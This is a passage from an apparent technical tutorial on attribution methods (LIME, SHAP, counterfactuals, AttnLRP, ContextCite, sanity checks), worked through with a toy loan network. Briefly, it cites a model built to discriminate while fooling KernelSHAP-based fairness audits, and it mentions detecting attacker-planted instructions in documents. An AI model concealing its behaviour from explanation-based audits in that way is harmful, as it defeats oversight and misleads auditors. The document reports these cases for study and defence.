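where E[M] is the average value of a mask. This estimates the network's mean output when the pixel is visible. To make a mask, the software keeps or drops each cell of a 7 × 7 grid with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Masking pixels independently would require many more samples, and scattered changes to single pixels can disturb a network out of all proportion. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. In one photograph of sheep, the second network had also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" pointed to the one black sheep.

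RISE, averaging over all eight on/off patterns, gives the loan applicant's three inputs marks of 1.25, 1.125 and 1. An input that the network ignored would get 0.875, the mean of the eight scores, rather than 0, so the marks are not contributions and only the differences between them are informative.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. It works in four steps:

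1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and describe any altered version by a list z of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
2. Draw random versions and run the network on each.
3. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², with at most K nonzero weights wᵢ.

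The weights wᵢ are the attributions. Choosing the best K parts exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes small weights to zero. It then refits the weights of the selected parts.

For the loan applicant, LIME can use all eight patterns and take D² to be the number of marks removed. With σ = 1, the fitted weights are (0.63, 0.27, 0.37). With σ = 0.5, patterns with at most one mark removed get almost all the weight in the fit, and the fitted weights become (0.51, 0.02, 0.49), close to occlusion. With a very large σ, every pattern counts equally and they become (0.75, 0.5, 0.25). The right σ can't be determined from the network. A small σ describes what happens when little changes, but increasing it averages in applicants who have little in common with this one.

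Ribeiro and colleagues showed that such a fit can expose a problem that a classifier's accuracy does not reveal. They trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out examples correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

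Repeated runs of LIME on the same input can give different attributions, because each run draws new random versions of the input. Suppose a run on the loan applicant draws only four versions, the original and the three with one mark removed. The fit gives (0.5, 0, 0.5). If another run draws the original and the three versions with only one mark left, the fit gives (0.75, 0.75, −0.25). The short history then seems to lower the score, although it never lowers any applicant's score.

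Real runs use thousands of samples, but real inputs also have many more parts. Later work has not supported the claim by Ribeiro and colleagues that their method is fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that when the method was run repeatedly on one case from a breast cancer data set, with a forest of 500 decision trees as the model, even the order of the top three features changed. It attributes this to the random samples and also to the lasso, which makes the fit more likely to include spurious features. *Green LIME* (2025) still lists instability as the most frequent criticism of the method, and notes that many samples are so far from the original that they get almost no weight, even though the model had to run on each.

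Fixing the random seed makes LIME's output repeatable, but it only hides the variation between runs. Drawing more samples reduces that variation, though nobody can tell in advance how many are enough. It is sensible to run LIME several times and report only the results that stay the same.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the group S are present. The method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output rises when input i arrives, and averages this rise over every possible order of arrival. With removed inputs set to 0, the missed payment has six orders to average over:

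| Order of arrival | Score before the missed payment | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment, debt, history | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| payment, history, debt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| debt, payment, history | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| history, payment, debt | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| debt, history, payment | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| history, debt, payment | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The rises add up to 4.5, so the missed payment's Shapley value is 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the debt and 0.25 for the short history, and the three values add up to the full 1.5. Occlusion uses only the orders in which the input arrives last.

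Many orders put the same group S before input i, so the average can also run over groups. For d inputs,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is its size.

For a given v, this is the only formula that satisfies four of the axioms behind integrated gradients, restated for games: completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. Symmetry here means that inputs that add the same amount to every group get equal values. The loan network shows why only one formula is possible. Its payoff is the sum of four simple payoffs: 1 if the missed payment is present, 1 if the debt is present, −1 if both are, and 0.5 if the missed payment and the short history are both present. In each of these, inputs that aren't involved get 0 by dummy, and the others split the amount equally by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, each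 input's value is the sum of its shares, so the missed payment gets 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The same argument works for any game, because every game can be written as a sum of simple games like these.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also gave (0.75, 0.5, 0.25). The two methods generally give different attributions, but they agree here because each hidden neuron is symmetric in the two inputs it depends on.

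### SHAP and the cost of exact values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and several earlier Shapley methods all explain an output with the same kind of formula, g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ. They asked for three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** When every input is present, g equals the model's output.
- **Missingness.** An input that is absent from the original gets zero.
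- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every group, its attribution does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME lacks the first, because the line it fitted with σ = 1 gives the loan applicant 1.54 instead of 1.5 and a spotless applicant 0.27 instead of 0.

Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP, and one of their algorithms, KernelSHAP, obtains the values from a regression like LIME's. It removes the limit on nonzero weights and replaces the proximity weight with

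π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of inputs present and C(d, |z|) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full groups, so the software imposes those two outputs as exact constraints. In the loan network the other six patterns all get a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns (0.75, 0.5, 0.25). With 15 inputs, a group of 1 or 14 gets 1,716 times the weight of a group of 7. LIME's weight, in contrast, keeps falling as more inputs disappear.

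Computing exact values requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ groups of inputs, which is over a billion for 30 inputs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Above that, software either samples groups for the regression or samples orders of arrival and averages the rises in output. With sampled orders, halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. The regression method, KernelSHAP, usually needs fewer model evaluations for the same accuracy, but the results of both methods vary between runs, as LIME's do. Exact values are easier to compute for some models. TreeSHAP computes them for collections of decision trees in reasonable time, and in a linear model with independent inputs each value is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the coefficient times the input's difference from its average.

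### What "removed" means

A loan network cannot run on an application with a blank field, so the software must replace each input it removes with some value. Suppose it removes our applicant's missed payment and debt but keeps the short history. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, and half have high debt, independently of whether they have missed a payment. Among applicants with a short history, only a quarter have missed a payment.

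| Replacement for the two inputs | Score | What the method compares the applicant with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Someone with neither mark |
| Average value, 0.5 each | 1.25 | A fictitious person with half of each mark |
| Marginal sampling: values drawn from all applicants | 1 | A mixture of people, ignoring how the inputs go together |
| Conditional sampling: values drawn from applicants with a short history | 0.75 | What one would expect knowing only about the short history |

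All four scores are correct outputs of the same network. People who use an average instead of sampling often do so to save computation, but the two methods agree only if the model is linear. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed that inputs are independent so that they could sample from the marginal distribution. Where they used averages, they also assumed that the model is linear. The standard software therefore usually computes marginal values, although SHAP was defined with conditional ones.

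Replacing parts of an image with zeros or averages can create misleading shapes. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the region left visible on a plain background is oval, a classifier may report a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings, so the method may score the patch as unimportant. Blurring measures the effect of removing fine detail while keeping the rough layout, whereas a grey replacement measures the effect of removing the whole region, plus any effect of the grey shape itself. The choice of replacement also affects LIME. *GLIME* (2023) compared LIME's top features under different replacement values and found that their average overlap stayed below 0.7, where 1 means identical sets, even with more than 2,000 samples. More sampling can't remove this difference, because runs with different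 replacement values estimate different quantities.

Marginal sampling can also create inputs that could never exist. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model whose third input feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third feature breaks this relationship, so the attribution depends on how the model behaves on inputs absent from its training data. They cite work by Slack and others that exploited this dependence with a model that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

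Conditional sampling keeps to realistic cases but can credit an input that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the model f = x1, with a second input, x2, that tends to match x1. If both inputs are 1 and they match 90 percent of the time, marginal sampling gives values of 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, while conditional sampling gives 0.3 and 0.2 because x2 helps predict x1.

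### The dispute over Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues concluded that neither kind of sampling is satisfactory and that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance. One of their objections to conditional values is that duplicating a column changes the result. For example, suppose a lender's rule flags anyone with a missed payment or high debt, and an applicant has both. If the two factors are equally common and independent, each receives half the attribution. If the lender stores the debt in two identical columns, the missed payment's share drops to a third, although every real applicant gets the same score as before. Someone auditing the model for bias could therefore change the attributions by choosing which columns to count as features.

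They also object to the linearity axiom, which makes sense for models that add up separate effects but gives odd results for others. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets 5. The equal split is reasonable if the question is what happens when an input is removed, since setting either to zero makes the product zero. But it doesn't help someone choose which input to adjust, because raising the first by 1 adds 10 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds only 1.

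The most direct reply came from Chen, Janizek and colleagues, a group that included both inventors of SHAP, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They accept that the two kinds of sampling disagree, but argue that each suits a different purpose. For explaining a bank's model to an applicant, they recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model". In their test on peer-to-peer loans, setting an applicant's top-ranked features to the average lowered the predicted risk of default much faster with marginal rankings than with conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because their model was linear in the log odds of default, and in such a model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change that comes from setting it to its average.

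Their other experiment, which is more informative, used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a sparse model tends to use one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values also give credit to the rest. Chen and colleagues add that a less sparse model spreads the credit by itself. This counters the objection that Shapley values have no coherent use, but Kumar and colleagues' practical complaints still apply, because conditional values depend on the list of columns and marginal values depend on impossible cases.

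Another criticism is that Shapley values can mislead even when they are computed exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some classifiers, irrelevant inputs get nonzero values and relevant ones get zero. An input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values determine the output regardless of the other inputs. The first fault occurs in the loan network. For the applicant with high debt, a short history and no missed payment, the high debt and lack of a missed payment together guarantee a score of 1, so the short history is irrelevant. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, marginal sampling still gives the short history a value of 0.06, because the method also considers groups in which the payment record is unknown.

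*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces these faults to the choice of v. It keeps the Shapley formula but bases v on whether a group of inputs is sufficient for the output. If v is 1 for a sufficient group and 0 for any other, the same applicant gets (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the irrelevant input correctly scores zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires scores to be zero for irrelevant inputs and for no others. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) finds the new functions at least as hard to compute as the old ones. The new scores also don't show the direction of an effect. The clean payment record, which lowers the applicant's score, gets the same 0.5 as the debt, which raises it, whereas their marginal Shapley values are −0.31 and 0.38. The new scores are therefore better for finding which facts guaranteed the result than for finding what raised or lowered it.

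### Counterfactual explanations

Neither kind of score is a reliable guide to how a person should change their inputs to raise the model's output. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and a person with x = 1, where the average x is 0. The Shapley value is 2, which seems to imply that a higher x would raise the output, but f(x) is already at its maximum and any change in x lowers it.

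A counterfactual explanation searches for a useful change directly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* states the search as an optimisation problem. Given an input x and a desired output y′, find the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs far from the target y′, and the second penalises inputs far from the original. The software solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. An optimiser that can train the network can usually solve for x′ too, though the fastest ones need gradients. Starting from several random points yields several counterfactuals.

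The distance d determines which changes count as small. The paper recommends summing |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ over the columns, where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much column k normally varies. Using absolute differences favours changing a few inputs over changing all of them slightly, and dividing by MADₖ stops a change from counting as small just because the column has a narrow range. A yes/no column where most people have the same value has a MAD of zero, so it needs a different scale.

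In the earlier example, the lender refuses scores of 1 or more, and the applicant has all three marks. If the target score is 0.9, every column is on the same scale and fractions are allowed, the nearest solution is (0, 0.9, 1), which means no missed payment and nine-tenths of a high debt. No real applicant could match this, and rounding the debt up to 1 gives a score of 1, which is still refused. If only zeros and ones are allowed, the smallest change that reverses the decision is to remove both the missed payment and the debt. The applicant can pay off the debt but can't undo the missed payment, and all four combinations that include a missed payment score 1 or more, so no change the applicant could make would reverse the decision.

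Both problems appeared in the paper's experiment with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test score. The first counterfactuals contained values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. Once the researchers allowed only the two real codes, the counterfactual for one Black student raised the test score from 28 to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white. This is useless as advice, but it proves that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the model ignores race. Counterfactuals for white students in the same model left race unchanged, and anyone who saw only those would have missed the bias.

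One remedy, called actionable recourse, is to hold fixed whatever a person cannot change. Even with this constraint, or with several counterfactuals to choose from, the combined changes can be unrealistic because the search treats the columns as independent. For example, it may raise someone's income without changing their job. The problem is worse for images, where the same search, with a distance that permits tiny changes to many pixels, produces adversarial examples, which look unchanged to a person but receive a different label.

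## Attributing the output of transformers and language models

A language model's output is harder to attribute than the single score a lender's network computes from a fixed set of columns. A model that answers questions about a contract may read thousands of tokens and write hundreds more, choosing each one based on all the tokens before it. The meaning of one token can depend on another, as when "not" reverses the meaning of "good" three words later. The analyst also has to choose which output to explain, commonly the log-probability of a statement the model has already written, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Occlusion removes one token at a time, so a 10,000-token prompt would need 10,000 runs.

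Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it in layers, some of which (the attention layers) bring in information from other tokens. An attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each vector. The weight that token j gives to token i, and the result for token j, are

Aⱼᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d), oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ vᵢ

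where d is the length of the keys and the softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights need no extra computation and look like attributions, so researchers often drew them as heatmaps over the text. These heatmaps can mislead because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. If a token gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two others whose values are 0.1 and 2, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.2, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more than twice as much.

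Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers and question-answering models. Most of the models were LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence, with one attention layer on top. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, both figures rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information about other words into each word's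 vector before the attention layer weighs it.

They then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review the original weights emphasised "waste", but they found weights that emphasised other words, such as "was", and gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights moved that output by a median of only 0.006. But in hospital notes that mentioned diabetes, where a few words determine the prediction, shuffling often changed it a lot.

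Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with parameters that it learned together with everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that an explanation can be informative without being the only one possible. They ran four tests:

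- **Equal weights.** On two sets of news texts, a network forced to weigh all words equally did almost as well as the original, so shuffling the weights there proves little.
- **Retraining.** They trained the same network from eight random starting points. For some texts the weights differed widely anyway, which makes the alternatives of Jain and Wallace less remarkable.
- **Reuse in a simpler network.** They fixed the weights in a network that sees each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.863 with equal weights, on a measure of accuracy (F1) whose maximum is 1.
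- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second network to imitate the first one's outputs with different weights. It succeeded on several data sets, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found by running a separate search for each text. In the simpler network, an adversary's weights scored only 0.700 on film reviews.

Both groups found that a network can reach the same predictions through different weights. The reuse test shows that the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. It doesn't show that the weights are faithful, because a word can be useful for the task without having driven this network's prediction.

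Evidence from transformers is similarly mixed. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) tested attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa 2. Rollout's scores did worse than random ones, but a version that also used gradients was among the best methods tested. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) averaged attention over all heads and layers, which worked nearly as well as the paper's own method on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model broke the instruction and 0.012 when it obeyed, too close to distinguish the two cases on a heatmap. Raw attention is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but it needs a removal test before anyone reports it as an explanation.

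### Relevance rules for attention layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output's relevance back through a network in proportion to contributions. Its standard rules assume fixed weights, but an attention layer multiplies quantities that it has itself computed from the input. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, adds rules for three operations:

- **Softmax.** If the scores zᵢ become weights aᵢ with relevance R(aᵢ), each score receives zᵢ(R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ)). Some relevance can stay behind in a constant term, since softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero.
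- **Products.** Two multiplied numbers share the relevance equally. In the example above, the contributions of 0.09 and 0.2 add up to 0.29. If that is also the relevance, the first token's weight and value get 0.045 each, and the second token's get 0.1 each.
- **Normalisation.** Transformers rescale their vectors between layers, and relevance passes through this step unchanged. The usual linear approximation would leave about 99 percent of it in the constant term.

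An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values, which would receive 0.09 and 0.2. Either variant takes about as much computation as one backward pass, whatever the length of the prompt, but needs more memory than removing tokens does.

To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The area between the two output curves should be large if the scores are faithful and near zero if they are random. AttnLRP had the largest area on both film reviews and Wikipedia text.

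*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure, correlation with occlusion (which the paper calls leave-one-out), on BERT, an older and smaller transformer. In these tests, CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on short film reviews, and the two tied on long ones.

| Method | Area between curves, film reviews (Achtibat and colleagues) | Area between curves, Wikipedia (Achtibat and colleagues) | Correlation with occlusion, short reviews (You and colleagues) | Correlation with occlusion, long reviews (You and colleagues) |
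|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

You et al. trace much of the disagreement to the softmax rule, because ignoring the softmax step in the middle and later layers raised the correlation with occlusion most. But occlusion is a doubtful standard, because it gives a score of zero to any word whose meaning another word repeats, just as it did to the loan applicant's high debt. In their own removal tests on short reviews, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant words slightly better than occlusion (0.83 against 0.78).

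The other objection from You and colleagues, that AttnLRP lacks implementation invariance, is harder to dismiss. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the product rule gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two, even though the function is the same. The softmax in a standard transformer prevents this particular reordering, and they could demonstrate the effect only in small networks without a softmax.

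Integrated gradients does poorly in both comparisons, but *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) ranks it above attention rollout and SHAP for a small sentiment classifier. Kancharla judged the explanations by eye and favoured integrated gradients partly because it highlighted words like "wonderful". This is evidence that its explanations are plausible, but the measured comparisons should count for more.

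*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore the signals that encode each token's position, and so lose some of the relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP's rules to elementary operations instead of whole layers, so developers don't have to write new ones for each architecture.

### Removing whole passages

Someone who asks a model about a long document usually wants to know which passages led to a statement, and has little use for 10,000 token scores. ContextCite answers this with a fit much like LIME's, using sentences as the parts:

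1. Draw random versions of the document, keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability.
2. For each version, compute the probability p that the model would write the same statement, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 becomes a fall from 2.2 to 0.
3. Fit a linear model with the lasso, which sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attributions.

The lasso saves runs because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, while occlusion would need 98. Across three data sets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and occlusion, and more runs improved its scores. Random deletion also handles repetition better than occlusion. If either of two sentences is enough to produce a statement, ContextCite deletes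 both in about a quarter of the versions, so it credits each with roughly half of the effect.

The scores identify what caused a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to look for instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. When such an attack succeeded, the planted text scored highest more than 95 percent of the time.

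*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates occlusion with less compute by running some of the removals on a smaller model, but its scores match the target model's less well as the smaller model shrinks. Deleting text can also leave the model with an odd document. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Steerling-8B, which was trained to reconstruct masked tokens, so masks can stand in for the removed text. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a different model.

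### Searching for interactions

A linear fit gives each part a single weight, so it cannot show that two parts act together. The loan network's score equals

f = x1 + x2 − x1x2 + 0.5 x1x3

The last two terms are interactions, which LIME's linear fit cannot represent. With all eight applicants counted equally, the fit has weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and a constant of 0.125. It predicts 1.375 instead of 1 for someone with only a missed payment and high debt.

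Testing every combination of inputs to find their interactions is feasible for three inputs but impractical for a text of 1,000 tokens, which has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples. SPEX, an algorithm from 2025, assumes that only a few of these groups matter. It chooses which tokens to mask using a scheme based on error-correcting codes, so that each large interaction leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, and then solves for those interactions without testing every group. Its successor, ProxySPEX, fits decision trees to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees, which needs fewer runs of the model than SPEX. Both can fail if an output depends on many small interactions.

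The extra runs are not always worthwhile. In the 98-sentence example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Interactions matter more for negation, or when an answer combines facts from two documents that are each useless alone.

### Influence that passes through generated text

Suppose a prompt states that each box holds 4 apples, that Anna has 3 boxes and that she eats 2 apples. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". If we attribute the last line to the prompt alone, the sentence about eating gets nearly all the credit, because the number of boxes and the apples in each affected the answer only through the 12, which the model had already written. ContextCite also misses this indirect influence when it explains a single statement, because it keeps the earlier part of the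 response fixed.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a remedy called CAGE. It applies any attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and the earlier generated sentences. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1 for each sentence. Say the first line depends equally on the two sentences about boxes, and the last line depends 0.6 on the first line and 0.4 on the sentence about eating. Each sentence about boxes then gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the credit for the answer, and the sentence about eating gets 0.4. If the matrix A holds all these shares, one formula adds up the influence along every path:

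Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. With a removal method, CAGE needs roughly one run per sentence of prompt and response, because a run with one sentence removed gives new probabilities for everything after it.

Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured coverage on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised coverage by 40 percent on average, and the largest increase was 134 percent, from 0.196 to 0.458. Coverage improved much more for removal methods than for integrated gradients, where it sometimes fell slightly.

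However, coverage is a lenient measure. In one of their examples, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so spreading credit evenly over the whole prompt would earn a perfect score. Their deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE improved all 80 reported results in the main comparison, by an average of 16 percent for arithmetic and 11 percent for the other two data sets.

CAGE's simplifications still limit what users can conclude. Discarding negative scores hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. The shares of credit given to the prompt always add up to 1, so CAGE would credit the prompt in full even if the model recalled the answer from training. ContextCite could give every sentence a score near zero in that case. Walker and Ewetz did not compare the two methods.

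### Choosing a method

| Question | Access needed | Prompt length | Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens influenced this output? | Weights | Any that fits in memory | AttnLRP | One backward pass |
| What happens if this part is missing? | Probabilities of a given text | Short | Occlusion | One run per part |
| Which passages led to this statement? | Probabilities of a given text | Long | ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs |
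| Which words or passages act together? | Probabilities of a given text | Short to medium | SPEX or ProxySPEX | More runs than a linear fit |
| How did the prompt affect an answer reached in several steps? | Depends on the method inside CAGE | Short to medium | CAGE | One attribution per generated sentence |

The choice of attribution method often depends on the user's access to the model. Many companies offer their models only as a service that returns text, without the weights or the probability of a chosen statement. A user can then delete a passage, generate the answer several times and count how often the statement still appears. This takes many more runs and gives rougher estimates, so it is practical only for checking a few suspected passages. With full access, it makes sense to run AttnLRP first and then check its scores by deleting the highest-scoring passages, because AttnLRP's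 relevance rules rely on approximations that deletion does not.

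## Testing whether attribution scores reflect the model

Most tests of attribution scores check something that should be true if the scores are faithful. For example, the scores should change when the network changes, and the output should fall when the highest-scoring inputs are deleted. It makes sense to start with tests that can rule out a method altogether, and to use more computation only on the methods that remain.

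### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a heatmap stays the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, it can't depend on anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by randomising an image classifier's weights from the output layer down, in 17 steps, and comparing each new map with the original. A second test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them.

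Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps, however, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. They closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions and uses no trained model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

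For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible in the maps after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs became random almost immediately, so the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero. Both methods multiply by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), so the shape of the input appears in the map whatever the gradient is. For a loan applicant whose only nonzero input is a missed payment, gradient times input gives zero to the other two inputs for any weights.

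Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain the failures. A picture of a digit contains nothing else, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to the digit, and faithful maps of both would look alike. They designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso alone for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained ones, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. They concluded that the test may be too lenient to distinguish between methods.

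Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test also favours noise. Two maps of random scores have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would get one of the best results. The gradients of deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which may be why they do well on the test. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from randomised weights.

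Their other objection is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of water, the layers above them can't either. The same applies to the loan network, whose output weights for h1 and h2 are −1 and 0.5. If we replace these with random numbers a and b, the gradient for the applicant with all three marks changes from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (b, 0, b). Once we take absolute values and rescale, as is usual, the two maps are identical, although each gradient is correct for its own network.

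Researchers still run the randomisation test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps before and after randomisation have low similarity, and takes this as evidence that they show what the model sees, but the test can't establish that much. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights. Failing on a task where the maps ought to differ is a good reason to drop a method, but passing is only a minimum requirement, and how much the maps change is a poor basis for ranking the methods that pass.

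### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the model's output after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with all inputs removed and restores them in the same order. The output should then rise early, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised both tests.

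For the applicant with all three marks, integrated gradients ranks the missed payment first, the high debt second and the short history third. Removing them in this order lowers the output from 1.5 to 1, then to 0, where it stays, for a mean area of 0.58. Gradient times input ties the missed payment with the short history and ranks the debt last. Removing the missed payment, then the history, then the debt gives outputs of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0, for a mean area of 0.92. Breaking the tie the other way gives the same area. The six possible orders average 0.86, so gradient times input does slightly worse than chance.

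The test seems to show that integrated gradients is better, but two other reasonable versions of it show the opposite:

| Test | Payment, debt, history (integrated gradients) | Payment, history, debt (gradient times input) | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, replacing inputs with 0 | 1.5, 1, 0, 0 (area 0.58) | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 (area 0.92) | Payment, debt, history |
| Deletion, replacing inputs with 0.5 | 1.5, 1.25, 1.25, 1 (area 1.25) | 1.5, 1.25, 1, 1 (area 1.17) | Payment, history, debt |
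| Insertion, starting from 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 (area 0.92) | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 (area 1.08) | Payment, history, debt |

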